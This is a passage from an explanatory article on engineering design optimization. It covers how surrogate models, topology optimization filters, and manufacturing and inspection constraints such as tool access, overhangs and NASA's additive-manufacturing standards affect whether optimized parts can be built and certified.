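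Drela concluded that the number of test conditions should grow in proportion to the number of design parameters, since each extra parameter lets the program shape the surface more finely. Every added condition requires more computation, which becomes a heavy load for a whole aircraft. Engineers can instead limit the number of parameters or forbid sharp curves, but they may then miss a much better design, and Drela knew of no clear way to choose the right limit. His study covers only two wing sections and one designer's judgment of them. Still, unlike the anecdotes, it shows the effect growing as he added parameters and weakening as he added test conditions.

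### Why learned surrogates bring the problem back

Even a surrogate model with small errors that average out to zero will mislead a search, because the search doesn't pick designs at random.

Suppose that 100 wings all have exactly the same drag, and that the surrogate's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2%. The wing with the lowest predicted drag will look about 5% better than average, purely because of its prediction error. This false improvement grows as the search covers more designs, reaching nearly 8% with 10,000 wings.

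A short calculation gives the limit on the damage. Let $f(x)$ be the drag in the full simulation and $\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x)$ the surrogate's prediction, where $e(x)$ is its error. The search returns $\hat x$, the design with the lowest predicted drag, while $x^*$ is the one that is really best. Since $\hat f(\hat x) \le \hat f(x^*)$, it follows that

$$f(\hat x) - f(x^*) \le e(x^*) - e(\hat x)$$

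The left side is the performance lost by trusting the surrogate. It can be large only if the surrogate underestimates the drag of the chosen design or overestimates that of the best one. The loss therefore depends on the surrogate's errors at those two designs, and its average error on test examples may be a poor guide to either.

In practice the errors are not independent, and they are usually largest where training examples are scarce. The radio-coil designers tried to prevent such errors by using more varied training examples, while the power-module designers corrected them by running full simulations in the regions their search had explored.

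Bayesian optimization checks the surrogate against the full simulation as it searches. The surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, predicts how each design will perform and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program uses both to choose a design, runs the full simulation on it, and updates the surrogate before choosing again. If a wing looked good only because of an error in the surrogate, the simulation exposes the error. *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (2025) compares this approach with the standard gradient-based method for shaping wings. As the title suggests, it is competitive when the number of variables is moderate.

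This procedure can correct a surrogate only for physics that the full simulation includes. If the full simulation leaves out a relevant effect, running it on every candidate will only make the surrogate reproduce that gap more accurately. *To CFD or Not to CFD?* (Adler, Gray and Martins, 2022) compares a detailed flow simulation with a simpler method to find out what happens when an optimizer relies on a model that misses relevant parts of the flow. The choice of simulation affected the optimized shape of a wing section.

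## Why does topology optimization produce parts that cannot be made?

Drela's program could only bend the surface of a wing section. Topology optimization has far more freedom because it can place or omit material at every point in a given space. The standard version searches for the stiffest part that a fixed amount of material allows, and the result is often a tangle of curved struts that would work well if it could be made. Joo (2022) recalls in *Structures Design*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory presentation, that the method spread fast in the 1990s and 2000s, until people realized there was no easy way to manufacture the designs. Metal 3D printing later revived interest in it.

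### The density method

The program divides the available space into small elements and gives each one a density $x_e$ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, fit the whole method into 99 lines of code. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is

$$\min_{x}\; c(x) = \mathbf{f}^{T}\mathbf{u} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{K}(x)\,\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{f}, \quad \sum_e v_e x_e \le V_{\max}, \quad 0 \le x_e \le 1$$

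Here $\mathbf{f}$ lists the forces on the part and $\mathbf{u}$ the displacements they cause. Their product $c$ is the compliance. For a single load, it equals the force times the distance the loaded point moves, so a part with half the compliance is twice as stiff. The equation $\mathbf{K}\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{f}$ expresses equilibrium by applying the law of a spring (stiffness times stretch equals force) to thousands of connected elements at once. The last two conditions limit the total volume of material and the density of each element.

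A density of 0.5 means little for a part that a shop will cut from solid steel. The method therefore makes intermediate densities a bad bargain, using a power law for the stiffness $E$ of each element:

$$E(x_e) = E_{\min} + x_e^{\,p}\,(E_0 - E_{\min})$$

$E_0$ is the stiffness of the solid material, and $E_{\min}$ is a tiny value that keeps the equations solvable where there is no material. The exponent $p$ is usually 3, so a half-dense element uses 50% of the material but has only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the stiffness. The search therefore gets a stiffer part from the same amount of material by filling some elements and emptying others.

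This rule already reflects a manufacturing requirement. With an exponent of 1, the densities in a flat part can represent the thickness of a sheet, and the problem is mathematically well behaved. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, explain that engineers penalize intermediate densities because manufacturing often rules out perforated or partly dense regions. To get a part that someone could cut out, engineers deliberately make the computed physics less favorable at those densities.

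### One iteration on a cantilever

In *STORX*, Mirzendehdel and Suresh (2026) describe an open-source program for teaching these methods. One of its examples is a cantilever, a beam fixed to a wall at one end and loaded at the other. The grid has 3,200 elements, the exponent is 3, and material may fill half the space. A run like this usually begins with every element at a density of 0.5, which gives the beam about an eighth of the stiffness of solid metal.

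The program first solves the equilibrium equations to find out how the beam deforms. It then calculates how much a little more material in each element would help:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_e} = -\,p\,x_e^{\,p-1}\,(E_0 - E_{\min})\;\mathbf{u}_e^{T}\mathbf{k}_0\mathbf{u}_e$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}_e$ holds the displacements at the corners of the element, and $\mathbf{k}_0$ is the stiffness matrix of an element of unit-stiffness material. The benefit is large where the element deforms a lot. In a cantilever, this happens at the top and bottom edges near the wall, where bending stretches and squeezes the beam most. An unloaded corner at the free end hardly deforms, so extra material there has almost no benefit.

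Next, the program updates each density:

$$x_e^{\text{new}} = x_e \sqrt{\frac{-\,\partial c / \partial x_e}{\lambda\, v_e}}$$

The program compares the benefit of material in each element with the number $\lambda$, which it adjusts until the total volume meets the limit. Suppose the benefit in an element near the wall is 1.44 times $\lambda$. Its density rises by a factor of 1.2, from 0.5 to 0.6, and its stiffness rises from 12.5% to 21.6% of the solid value. If the benefit in an element elsewhere is only 0.49 times $\lambda$, its density falls to 0.35 and its stiffness to about 4%. The program caps how much each density can change in one step.

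In the next round, the stiffened element carries more of the load and the weakened one carries less, which widens the difference between them. After a few hundred rounds, most elements are nearly solid or nearly empty. The calculation does not model the milling cutter, mold or printer that would make the part.

### Checkerboards and ever finer struts

The method often fills large areas with a checkerboard of solid and empty elements when it is run exactly as described. Sigmund and Petersson report that two studies in the mid-1990s traced these patterns to bad numerical modeling, which overestimates the stiffness of checkerboards. Researchers had at first thought the patterns were some kind of optimal fine structure.

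Two solid squares that meet only at a corner share a point in the program's grid, so the simulation passes forces between them. In real metal, that joint would have no width and could carry no load. *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013) shows checkerboards of such squares spreading through the region of high shear stress in a cantilever of 80 by 40 elements. Their computed energy was slightly lower than that of the evenly filled regions.

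Checkerboards come from a simulator error, and a better simulator helps. Elements with eight or nine calculation points instead of four prevent most checkerboards, but they take much more computing time. In one example with the power law, they worked only for exponents below 2.29. Another common response is to smooth the final picture until the squares disappear. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it ignores the underlying problem, and they warn that many commercial programs smooth their output automatically. An engineer could then see a clean drawing of a part whose computed stiffness is false.

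Finer grids cause a different problem. Sigmund and Petersson show a standard test beam optimized with 600 elements and again with 5,400. The second design has many more and thinner members, although the finer grid should have produced the same structure in more detail.

The physics is right in this case. Replacing a few large holes with many small ones, while keeping the volume the same, generally makes the part stiffer. The design can always be improved further this way, so the original problem has no best design. The coarse grid had been setting a minimum thickness that nobody had written down. A finer grid makes the simulation more accurate but the part harder to build, which is a good sign that a requirement was left out.

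### How one filter treats both

The usual remedy for both problems is a filter that replaces each element's density with a weighted average over its neighborhood:

$$\tilde{x}_e = \frac{\sum_i h_{ei}\, x_i}{\sum_i h_{ei}}, \qquad h_{ei} = \max\bigl(0,\; r_{\min} - \text{dist}(e,i)\bigr)$$

The radius $r_{\min}$ determines how far the averaging reaches. In the STORX cantilever it is 1.5 element widths, so an element has a weight of 1.5 in its own average, each neighbor that shares an edge with it has 0.5, and each diagonal neighbor has about 0.09.

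On a perfect checkerboard, a solid element has four empty neighbors across its edges and four solid ones on the diagonals. The filter therefore gives it a density of about 0.48, and gives an empty element about 0.52. The pattern becomes an almost even gray, and the power law gives gray material only 11% to 14% of full stiffness. The checkerboard now scores badly, even though the error in the simulator remains.

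The same average prevents very thin struts, because a bar much narrower than the radius also turns gray. This works on every grid only if the engineer fixes the radius as a real length, such as 2 mm, because a radius of 1.5 elements shrinks whenever the elements do.

A filtered part has blurred edges, so many programs follow the filter with a projection that pushes densities above a threshold toward 1 and the rest toward 0:

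$$\hat{x}_e = \frac{\tanh(\beta\eta) + \tanh\bigl(\beta(\tilde{x}_e - \eta)\bigr)}{\tanh(\beta\eta) + \tanh\bigl(\beta(1-\eta)\bigr)}$$

With a threshold $\eta$ of 0.5 and a sharpness $\beta$ of 8, a density of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and 0.4 becomes 0.17.

The first filters of this kind averaged the sensitivities instead of the densities. They worked, but in 1998 nobody had proved that the modified problem had a solution. Sigmund and Petersson, one of whom had invented the filter, acknowledged that with rule-of-thumb methods of this sort "one simply produces pictures that people want to see". For the density filter, Bourdin (2001) proved in *Filters in topology optimization* that a best design exists for the filtered problem and that finer grids converge on a solution.

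### Minimum thickness and mounting surfaces

Minimum thickness is the easiest manufacturing requirement to state, because it follows from the size of a workshop's smallest cutter or a printer's narrowest line. The filter radius approximately sets this minimum. Another method limits the design's total edge length, which also stops the endless subdivision. But Sigmund and Petersson point out that this still allows very thin bars in places, because the design can use less edge length elsewhere to stay within the limit.

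Surfaces where the part meets something else are similarly easy to protect if the engineer remembers to specify them. Mirzendehdel and Suresh optimized a small plastic gripper that mounts on circular edges. The program kept those edges by setting the density of the elements along them to 1 and preventing the search from removing them. Compliance fell to 0.32 of its reference value without this rule and to 0.33 with it, so keeping the mounting surface reduced stiffness by about 3%, subject to rounding.

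### Reaching the metal with a cutter

A milling machine can remove metal only where its cutter fits, and the shank and holder behind the cutter need room too. Mirzendehdel, Behandish and Nelaturi (2020), in *Topology Optimization with Accessibility Constraint for Multi-Axis Machining*, turn this into a condition on every point $\mathbf{x}$ that belongs to the raw block $\Omega_0$ but not to the finished part $\Omega$:

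$$\forall\,\mathbf{x} \in \Omega_0 \setminus \Omega \;\; \exists\, R,\, \mathbf{t},\, \mathbf{k} \in K: \quad \mathbf{x} = R\mathbf{k} + \mathbf{t} \;\;\text{and}\;\; (RT + \mathbf{t}) \cap O = \varnothing$$

$K$ is the cutter, $T$ is the whole tool including its holder, and $O$ is the part together with the clamps that hold it. For each point of waste metal, there must be some rotation $R$ and shift $\mathbf{t}$ of the tool that brings a point $\mathbf{k}$ of the cutter there without the tool running into anything. (Touching a surface doesn't count as a collision.)

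A condition that is either true or false gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. The program therefore calculates how much the tool would overlap with the part and clamps in each position. For each point in the block, it takes the smallest overlap over all the ways of getting the cutter there. Zero means that the cutter can reach the point. The program mixes this measure into the sensitivities,

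$$S = (1 - w)\,S_{\text{stiffness}} + w\,S_{\text{access}}$$

and the search then tends to leave metal in places that would be hard to reach. The weight $w$ was 0.5 in most of the examples.

The price varied enormously:

| Part | Directions from which the tool could approach | Compliance compared with the unrestricted design |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cantilever | One side | 2.4 or 4.2 times, depending on the side |
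| Flat cantilever | Two opposite sides | 1.3 times |
| Solid cantilever | One side | 8.6 times |
| Solid cantilever | Two opposite sides | 2.9 times |
| Titanium bracket | Six | 1.13 times |
| Quadcopter frame | Ten | 2.45 times |
| Support bracket | Ten | Less than 1% difference |

A ratio of 4.2 means that the part bends 4.2 times as far under the same load. The flat cantilever is an especially hard case because the unrestricted design relies on closed holes, and a tool moving in the plane of the beam cannot reach them.

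The 13% figure for the titanium bracket is hard to interpret because the unrestricted design had essentially no unreachable metal when six directions were available, and one caption describes the two designs as the same. Some of the difference may be a side effect of the penalty.

In the last two rows, the metal that no cutter could reach in the unrestricted design came to about 18% of the original block for the support bracket and 7% for the quadcopter frame. Yet when the program enforced access, the bracket lost almost no stiffness, while the frame became less than half as stiff. The amount of unreachable metal in an unrestricted design is evidently a poor guide to how much stiffness the part will lose when access is enforced. One likely reason is that these problems have many local optima, as Sigmund and Petersson note, and some have different designs with nearly equal scores. If one of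 those designs can be machined, meeting the requirement barely lowers the score, but an engineer can't know that before running the search. Mirzendehdel and colleagues caution that their examples do not correspond to real industrial set-ups.

### Molds and overhangs

For a casting, the mold has to come off. If each half of a mold slides away in a straight line, the part can have no undercuts or internal cavities along that line. In a density grid, this becomes a simple rule for each column of elements. Moving outward from the surface where the mold halves meet, the density may stay the same or fall, but it may never rise again:

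$$x_1 \ge x_2 \ge x_3 \ge \dots$$

A hook or a buried hole would need solid material above an empty element, which the rule forbids.

Printing removes that restriction but introduces another. Most metal printers build a part upward in thin layers, and a surface that leans out too far over empty space will sag or curl. By a common rule of thumb, slopes shallower than about 45 degrees need temporary supports underneath. *Current and future trends in topology optimization for additive manufacturing* (Liu, Gaynor and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that removing supports accounts for 40% to 70% of the cost of a printed product.

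Tabarraei and Bhuiyan (2025), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Topology Optimization for Self-Supporting Structures in Additive Manufacturing*, use an overhang filter that an earlier researcher had developed. The search proposes a blueprint density $b_{i,j}$ for the element in layer $i$ and column $j$. The filter then calculates the density that would actually print:

$$\rho_{i,j} = \min\bigl(b_{i,j},\; s_{i,j}\bigr), \qquad s_{i,j} = \max_{k \in \{-1,\,0,\,1\}} \rho_{i-1,\,j+k}$$

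Here $s_{i,j}$ is the highest printed density among the three elements just below, and the element can be no denser than that. If the blueprint calls for solid metal but those three have densities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the element prints at 0.2. On a grid of squares, this amounts to a 45-degree limit. The program calculates compliance from the printed densities, so unsupported metal in the blueprint adds nothing to the score. (Minimum and maximum have sharp corners that upset a gradient-based search, so the program uses smooth approximations.)

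Tabarraei and Bhuiyan tried the filter on a cantilever with a load at its tip. The unfiltered design had long horizontal members that a printer could not build unaided. The filter replaced many of them with diagonal members, and compliance rose slightly. When the researchers moved the load to the middle of the free end, the best unrestricted design was symmetrical from top to bottom, but the printable one was not, because up and down are not equivalent in printing.

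### When a design obeys the rule and still fails

Manufacturing rules can have loopholes too. In *Topology optimization for additive manufacturing with length scale, overhang, and building orientation* (2022), the overhang rule checks the slope of the surface at each point. The search produced triangles that hang point-down in empty space. Their sides are steep enough to pass, but the printer would have to start each triangle in midair.

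The filter with three supporting elements does not allow this, because the tip of the triangle would have nothing below it. Researchers who prefer the slope rule have had to add a second rule. *Reducing computational effort in topology optimization considering the deformation in additive manufacturing* (2024) combines a limit on the slope with a limit on shapes that bulge downward. Liu and colleagues describe a more physical approach, which simulates the half-built part after each layer and penalizes any stage that would sag under its own weight. This approach avoids the hanging points but takes more computation.

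A part can follow a design rule and still fail to print. Liu and colleagues report a test in which engineers designed a steel beam to respect the 45-degree limit, so it should have needed no supports. They printed it in three orientations on a production machine. Two copies came out well, but the one aligned with the direction in which the roller spreads fresh powder failed. The researchers suspect that heat had warped the part slightly and that, in this orientation, the roller struck it. The 45-degree rule summarized what usually prints, but it held only for some orientations. This is a case of narrow test conditions, although the fault lay in the rule and not in the simulation of the finished beam.

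### Trapped powder and heat

When a printer melts metal powder to make a part with a closed cavity, loose powder and any supports inside the cavity are trapped. But closed cells can also improve a part's performance. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploiting Advanced Manufacturing Capabilities* (2022), James Guest, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, said that structures with closed walls perform much better than foams or open trusses but are harder to make. He added that designers can open pores in the walls without losing too much stiffness.

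A program has to detect closed cavities before it can remove them, which is difficult because no single element shows whether a cavity is closed. One method uses an imaginary temperature, unrelated to how hot the real part will get. It simulates heat flow as if empty space produced heat and conducted it well, solid metal insulated, and the outside of the part were cold. Heat escapes easily from an open channel but builds up in a sealed cavity, so limiting the highest temperature prevents sealed cavities.

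The heat of metal printing is harder to account for. A laser melts each spot of metal, which shrinks as it cools and pulls on the metal around it. The part can warp, crack its supports or tear away from the plate it sits on. Liu and colleagues report that full simulations of this process are too slow to run inside a search and rarely supply the derivatives that the search needs. As an approximation, engineers can measure the shrinkage once and apply it to the whole part as a load, which can cut simulation time from days to minutes. One group used a fast simulation of this kind to redesign the supports for a titanium implant. The new supports were 45% lighter and prevented the cracks that had appeared with standard ones.

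Engineers can also keep the design unchanged and correct for the warping afterward. Commercial programs predict how the part will distort, then bend the digital model the opposite way, so the printed part should come out close to the intended shape.

### A spacecraft bracket and a wing

*Computational Engineering and Design Tools for Additive Manufacturing* (Carter, Seker and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory redesigned a bracket for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that the laboratory built to study the Sun. The original was hollow aluminum, already light and stiff, but topology optimization reduced its weight by 65%. The laboratory printed the new bracket and tested it to flight specifications, and its vibrations closely matched the simulation. Guest, whose team worked on the bracket, says it also needed no printing supports.

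The spacecraft launched in 2018 with the original bracket instead of the optimized one, and Carter and colleagues give the schedule as the reason. The case is good evidence that the method can produce a part that engineers can build and test successfully, but not that this bracket would have survived the mission.

The bracket was also a favorable case because its loads were well defined. Mirzendehdel and Suresh note that parts optimized for a single load often do badly under others. A common fix is to minimize the average compliance over several loads, but someone must first list those loads.

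Joo reports a larger test, on an aircraft wing. The Air Force laboratory used topology optimization to lay out the internal structure. The finished wing weighed 44 pounds, and a contractor's version weighed 57. The laboratory's wing broke at 14.1 times the force of gravity, and the contractor's at 10.0. The laboratory's wing was slightly more flexible, though, and neither wing met the target for how far the tip could bend.

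The laboratory's wing also cost more. Joo's presentation puts labor and materials at about $120,000 for the laboratory's design and $46,000 for the contractor's. Joo wants to use these methods for low-cost aircraft, so a wing that costs more than twice as much could be unacceptable even if it met the requirements for weight and strength.

### What the tools now handle

The geometric rules have become routine. Carter and colleagues list symmetry, minimum member size, draw direction, constant cross-section and overhang angle as the most common manufacturing options in optimization software. Two major commercial packages had adopted overhang filters by 2018. By 2026, similar rules were also available in teaching software. STORX provides minimum feature size, protected regions and symmetry as plug-ins, and a student can add a new rule by writing just two functions. One changes the densities before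 the simulation, and the other carries the sensitivities back through that change. Tabarraei and Bhuiyan's program calculates the sensitivities automatically, which removes most of the mathematical work of adding a rule.

Requirements that depend on the manufacturing process are less settled. Working methods exist for tool access and printing distortion, but the access method needs models of the actual cutters and clamps, and distortion depends on the machine, the material and how the part sits on the build plate. Ole Sigmund, co-author of the 99-line program, argued at the National Academies workshop that engineers can optimize for manufacturability only if they can quantify it. William King of the University of Illinois replied that working out how to quantify it was a key gap.

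People still do much of the work of turning an optimized design into a makeable part by hand. The search returns a rough mesh of surviving elements, and according to Carter and colleagues, turning it into a usable digital model accounts for most of the manual labor in the process. Engineers often simplify the curved struts into standard shapes along the way. Liu and colleagues warn that this step often loses a sizable part of the improvement the search found.

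## Why can some optimized parts not be inspected?

Even a well-designed part can be defective, because metal printing leaves small flaws inside almost every part, and the flaws differ from copy to copy. If a flaw could cause a disaster, engineers have to find it, or show that it is not there, before they use the part. This is difficult for many topology-optimized parts because their struts, curves and hidden surfaces interfere with the usual inspection methods. The simulation may accurately predict the strength of flawless metal, but the optimization objective has no term for whether the part can be inspected.

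### Flaws in the metal

*Agency Additive Manufacturing (AM) Certification Support Team (AACT) Risk Reduction* (Park, Tilson and colleagues, 2024) is a NASA report on safety-critical printed parts that nobody can fully inspect. It describes how these flaws form when a laser melts layers of metal powder. If neighboring tracks of melted metal do not overlap enough, they leave an irregular gap. Too much heat vaporizes some of the metal and can trap a bubble. Other bubbles are already in the powder grains. Most of these flaws are tiny and harmless, but printed metal can contain orders of magnitude more of them than rolled or forged metal.

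A supplier can check a conventional rolled metal plate by ultrasound before anyone cuts a complicated shape from it. A 3D printer makes the metal and the shape at the same time, so there is never a simple block to inspect.

In one build of a nickel alloy, a ventilation fault left many gaps between tracks. The metal yielded at about the same stress as good metal but stretched much less before it broke. Flaws usually matter more under repeated loading, where they can start cracks. In a study of titanium test bars that Park and colleagues cite, the flaws that led to failure were above the 98th percentile in size. The metal's average quality is therefore a poor guide to how long a part will last, and inspectors need to find the worst flaws.

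### How small a flaw matters?

For a part whose failure could be catastrophic, NASA engineers assume that it already contains a flaw in the worst possible place. They calculate how fast the flaw would grow into a crack, and the part typically has to survive four times its planned service life. Let $a_{\text{crit}}$ be the largest starting flaw that passes this test, and $a_{\text{det}}$ the smallest that an inspection reliably finds. The inspection can protect the part only if

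$$a_{\text{det}} < a_{\text{crit}}$$

Detecting a flaw "reliably" usually means finding it 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. One way to demonstrate this is to find all 29 known flaws of the same size in a test, since a method with only a 90% chance of catching each one would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. The smallest size that passes this test is larger than the smallest flaw an inspector has ever seen.

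Optimization can make both sides of the inequality worse. A standard formula from fracture mechanics gives the crack size at which a part breaks:

$$a_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K_c}{Y\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here $K_c$ is the toughness of the metal, $\sigma$ is the stress, and $Y$ depends on the shape of the crack and the part. Raising the stress by 20% reduces the critical crack size by about 31%. A search for the lightest part within a stress limit removes lightly loaded metal and raises the stress in what remains, so smaller flaws become dangerous. The part's intricate shape also makes these flaws harder to find. Quality Magazine adds that every surface of a truly optimized shape matters and has to be inspected. In a part with more metal than it needs, only the surfaces that meet other parts may be critical.

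### Dye, sound and X-rays

Dye penetrant is the simplest of the main methods. An inspector coats the part with a dye that seeps into surface cracks, rinses off the excess, and looks for the dye that remains. This works only on surfaces the inspector can see, which rules out most internal channels. Rough printed surfaces also trap dye where there are no cracks. Machining or etching can prevent this, but only where the tool or chemical can reach.

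An ultrasound probe can find flaws below the surface by sending sound into the metal and recording the echoes. The method needs an accessible surface, preferably smooth and continuous, and a part simple enough for the inspector to interpret the echoes. In a lattice, the surfaces of the struts would also produce echoes. Immersing the part in liquid helps sound enter through a rough surface but does not simplify the shape.

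Eddy-current probes, which detect how a flaw disturbs small electric currents in the metal, reach only a few millimeters deep. Park and colleagues cite tests on printed metal that detected flaws of about 0.2 mm in one case and 0.5 mm in others. They caution that a flaw would probably have to be larger for a probe to find it reliably.

X-ray tomography is the best method for complicated interiors. A scanner takes X-ray images from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional model. This avoids a problem with single X-ray images, in which struts at different depths overlap. But enough X-rays have to pass through the part, and the fraction that does falls exponentially with the thickness $t$ of the metal:

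$$I = I_0\,e^{-\mu t}$$

If 1 cm of an alloy lets through a tenth of the X-rays, 3 cm lets through a thousandth. The part also has to be X-rayed from many sides, so a wide plate that is thin from front to back may still be too thick edge-on. Steel and nickel alloys are harder to scan than aluminum or titanium. More powerful X-rays penetrate further but can blur the image, because the beam comes from a larger spot. The sharpest scanners need samples about a millimeter across, which an inspector would have to cut out of the part.

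Tomography also lacks a widely accepted procedure for measuring how often it misses flaws. Even if an image clearly shows the inside of a lattice, the inspection may not meet NASA's requirement for a demonstrated detection rate.

### Lattices with deliberate defects

In *Determination of Strut Quality Factors in Additively Manufactured Lattices*, DiNova, Flynn and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which defects an inspector most needs to catch. They printed 256 small titanium lattices, most with a deliberate defect in one strut. They scanned the lattices by X-ray tomography, crushed them, and estimated the work needed to break the defective strut. On their scale, a sound strut scored 1 and a missing strut scored 0.

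| Defect | Score |
|---|---|
| Strut thinned by 75% over a short length | 0.11 |
| Strut thinned by 75% over a medium length | 0.17 |
| Strut with a 75% slant | 0.65 |
| Strut with a 50% slant | 1.00 |
| Strut 50% too thick | 1.33 |

Inspectors could therefore concentrate on thinned struts and sharp kinks, but checking only the shape of the struts would have directed them to the wrong place in five samples, which broke away from the planned defect. The scans suggested that this happened because the altered sections had solidified well, while the metal around them contained accidental cracks and pores.

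The scans had a pixel size of 20 micrometers, but a flaw usually has to cover several pixels before anyone can distinguish it from noise. DiNova and colleagues did not measure how many flaws an inspector would miss, and they left the minimum inspection settings to future work. Their samples were also easy to scan because each was only about a centimeter tall and made of thin, exposed struts. Even so, when they put a lattice inside the crushing machine, they had to move it farther from the X-ray source, which raised the pixel size to 35 micrometers.

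A lattice enclosed in a solid shell is even harder to inspect. Palomino, McClelland and colleagues write in *Design for Internal Lattice Structures with Application in Additive Manufacturing* that industry barely uses such structures, partly because it lacks ways to validate them. They proposed investigating magnetic resonance imaging and ultrasound for checking finished parts.

### How NASA put the requirement in writing

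NASA already required inspection of safety-critical parts before metal printing became common. Engineers now have to consider whether a printed part's shape allows inspection, which was less necessary with conventional parts because they were generally easy to inspect.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center published the *Standard for Additively Manufactured Spaceflight Hardware by Laser Powder Bed Fusion* (MSFC-STD-3716) in 2017. It covered metal parts made by fusing powder with lasers, for spaceflight uses that require high reliability. NASA (2018) introduced its safety staff to the standard's requirements in a December webinar. NASA says an agency-wide standard followed because the need was too urgent to wait for national standards organizations.

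That standard, NASA-STD-6030, which NASA (2021) published in April 2021, includes a short questionnaire about manufacturing risk. For metal parts made by lasers and powder, the questions are, in slightly simplified form:

| Question | Points for "no" |
|---|---|
| Can inspectors reliably check all surfaces and volumes, or does the design permit adequate proof testing? | 5 |
| Can a shop fully remove the rough printed surface wherever fatigue is critical? | 3 |
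| Can a shop reach every surface that touched a printing support, and remove the rough layer there? | 3 |
| Are walls and protrusions at least eight melt tracks thick? | 2 |
| Can the critical regions print without supports? | 2 |

A total of 5 or more means high manufacturing risk. Only the inspection question can by itself put a part in this category. A part with thin walls that also needs supports in critical regions would score only 4.

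The standard combines this score with judgments of how bad a failure would be, from Class A (catastrophic, for example) to Class C (negligible), and how heavily the metal is loaded. To count as lightly loaded, a metal part needs, among other things, at least 30% more ultimate strength than its normal safety factor requires. A search that minimizes weight will tend to use up that margin, so an optimized part could easily end up in the riskiest subclass.

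A team may still use a part with a high-risk rating, but it has to account for the missing inspection. NASA requires inspection of the full surface and volume of Class A and Class B parts, with stricter proof of the detection rate for Class A. The team must document any region that the inspection cannot cover and fully justify any substitute for it. An uninspectable part that could fail catastrophically from a crack does not meet NASA's fracture rules as written, so either a fracture control board has to approve another approach or the mission has to accept a higher risk.

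The 2021 edition is still current. NASA's list of standards in this field, *Materials and Processes, Parts*, shows no revision to it, and NASA (2026) revalidated its companion standard on printing equipment in January 2026 without changes. The 2021 edition refers readers to the 2017 standard for more advice on inspection methods.

### When inspection is impossible

Park and colleagues suggest comparing $a_{\text{crit}}$ with the flaws that a printer makes in normal operation. They illustrate this with a part that has lightly loaded flanges, a thick block of metal and highly stressed tubes. Inspectors can check the flanges in the usual way. X-rays barely penetrate the thick block, but the stress there is low, so only an unusually large flaw would be dangerous. The engineers could accept the block if they had good evidence that the printer had not made such a flaw. In the tubes, flaws of ordinary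 size would be enough to cause failure. Better inspection would not make the tubes safe, so the engineers would have to thicken the walls or improve the printing process.

**Proof testing** loads the finished part more heavily than normal service will. For the usual kind of proof test, NASA considers a location adequately tested only if the stress there exceeds the operating stress by a required factor. This can be hard to achieve in a part with many struts. Pressurizing a tube, for example, may not reproduce the bending it will undergo during launch. Tests that reliably break any part with a dangerous flaw are rarer, and NASA warns that demonstrating their adequacy is "non-trivial".

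**In-process monitoring** uses cameras and other sensors to watch each layer before the next one covers it. This can reveal flaws in places that inspectors cannot reach later. Many of the signals are false alarms, often because the laser remelts the spot and repairs it on the next pass. *Role of NDE and In-Situ Process Monitoring in Managing Risk*, a NASA abstract, calls interpreting these signals the most challenging obstacle. ASTM's *WK82605*, a proposed specification for printers that make spaceflight parts, states that sensors do not guarantee quality, though combining their data can reduce the risk of missing a serious defect. Park and colleagues conclude that monitoring cannot yet replace inspection of the finished part.

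**Witness samples** are test pieces that the printer makes alongside the part for engineers to cut up or pull apart. They are good at revealing problems that affect the whole build, such as the ventilation fault, but they can miss a flaw in a single strut. They may also contain a different mix of flaws from the part. Park and colleagues show that the flaws in a printed copper alloy varied with specimen thickness, so a thick test bar may not represent a thin strut.

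Engineers can combine this evidence to estimate the probability of failure. US aviation regulators have set a target of one failure in a billion flight cycles for individual titanium engine components assessed this way. At NASA, the acceptable probability varies between programs.

### Designing for inspection

Planning for inspection is cheaper before a part is printed. Park and colleagues advise engineers to calculate the critical flaw size during design, lower the stress where inspection will be difficult, and keep awkward features where the part has strength to spare. Quality Magazine reports that some designers simplify a shape so that it can be inspected with a cheaper method than tomography, but calls this a significant trade-off. Neither source quantifies how such changes affect weight or stiffness.

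Inspection is also missing from the most common manufacturing options that Carter and colleagues list for optimization software. Some of the existing mathematics might work for inspection too. The tool-access method checks whether a cutter can reach each point without hitting the part, and a similar calculation could check whether an ultrasonic probe can reach each surface. A program could also limit the thickness of metal along an X-ray's path. But these rules would cover only access. A surface within the probe's reach can still be too rough to test, and X-rays can pass through a strut without showing a thin crack that lies at the wrong angle.

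A part that is easy to inspect can still be fragile. Park and colleagues warn that a highly optimized structure may concentrate its load in a few small regions and fail catastrophically if one of them breaks. A more conventional design might spread the load to other members. The lattices that DiNova and colleagues crushed had some of this redundancy, since they kept carrying load after the first strut broke. An optimizer that removes every strut the intact part does not need would remove that redundancy too.

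### A requirement that can change without the design

Minimum thickness depends on the equipment, but it can usually be stated as a single number. If a printer's melt track is 0.1 mm wide, NASA's eight-track question becomes a 0.8 mm threshold, which a program can check from the drawing.

The answer to the inspection question depends on the scanner, the surface finish, how well the inspectors have demonstrated their detection rate, and how small a flaw they need to find, as well as the part's drawing. ASNT, a professional society for nondestructive testing, notes that in-process monitoring might lower a part's risk rating if engineers could qualify it as a quantitative measure of part quality. A bracket that scores 5 points on the inspection question today could then score 0 with no change to its shape.

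The acceptable risk can also change. Park and colleagues note that a robotic mission might tolerate a higher probability of failure than a crewed one. If an engineer builds an inspection limit into an optimizer for a robotic probe, someone will have to revisit that limit before using the program to design a part for a crewed mission.

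## Why are omitted requirements pushed to extremes?

Parts optimized for minimum weight often end up harder to inspect than ordinary ones, even though nothing in the objective rewards that. Similarly, the lens with no size limit came out more than 20 meters thick. A beam simple enough to solve by hand shows why optimization produces such extremes.

### A beam that turns into foil

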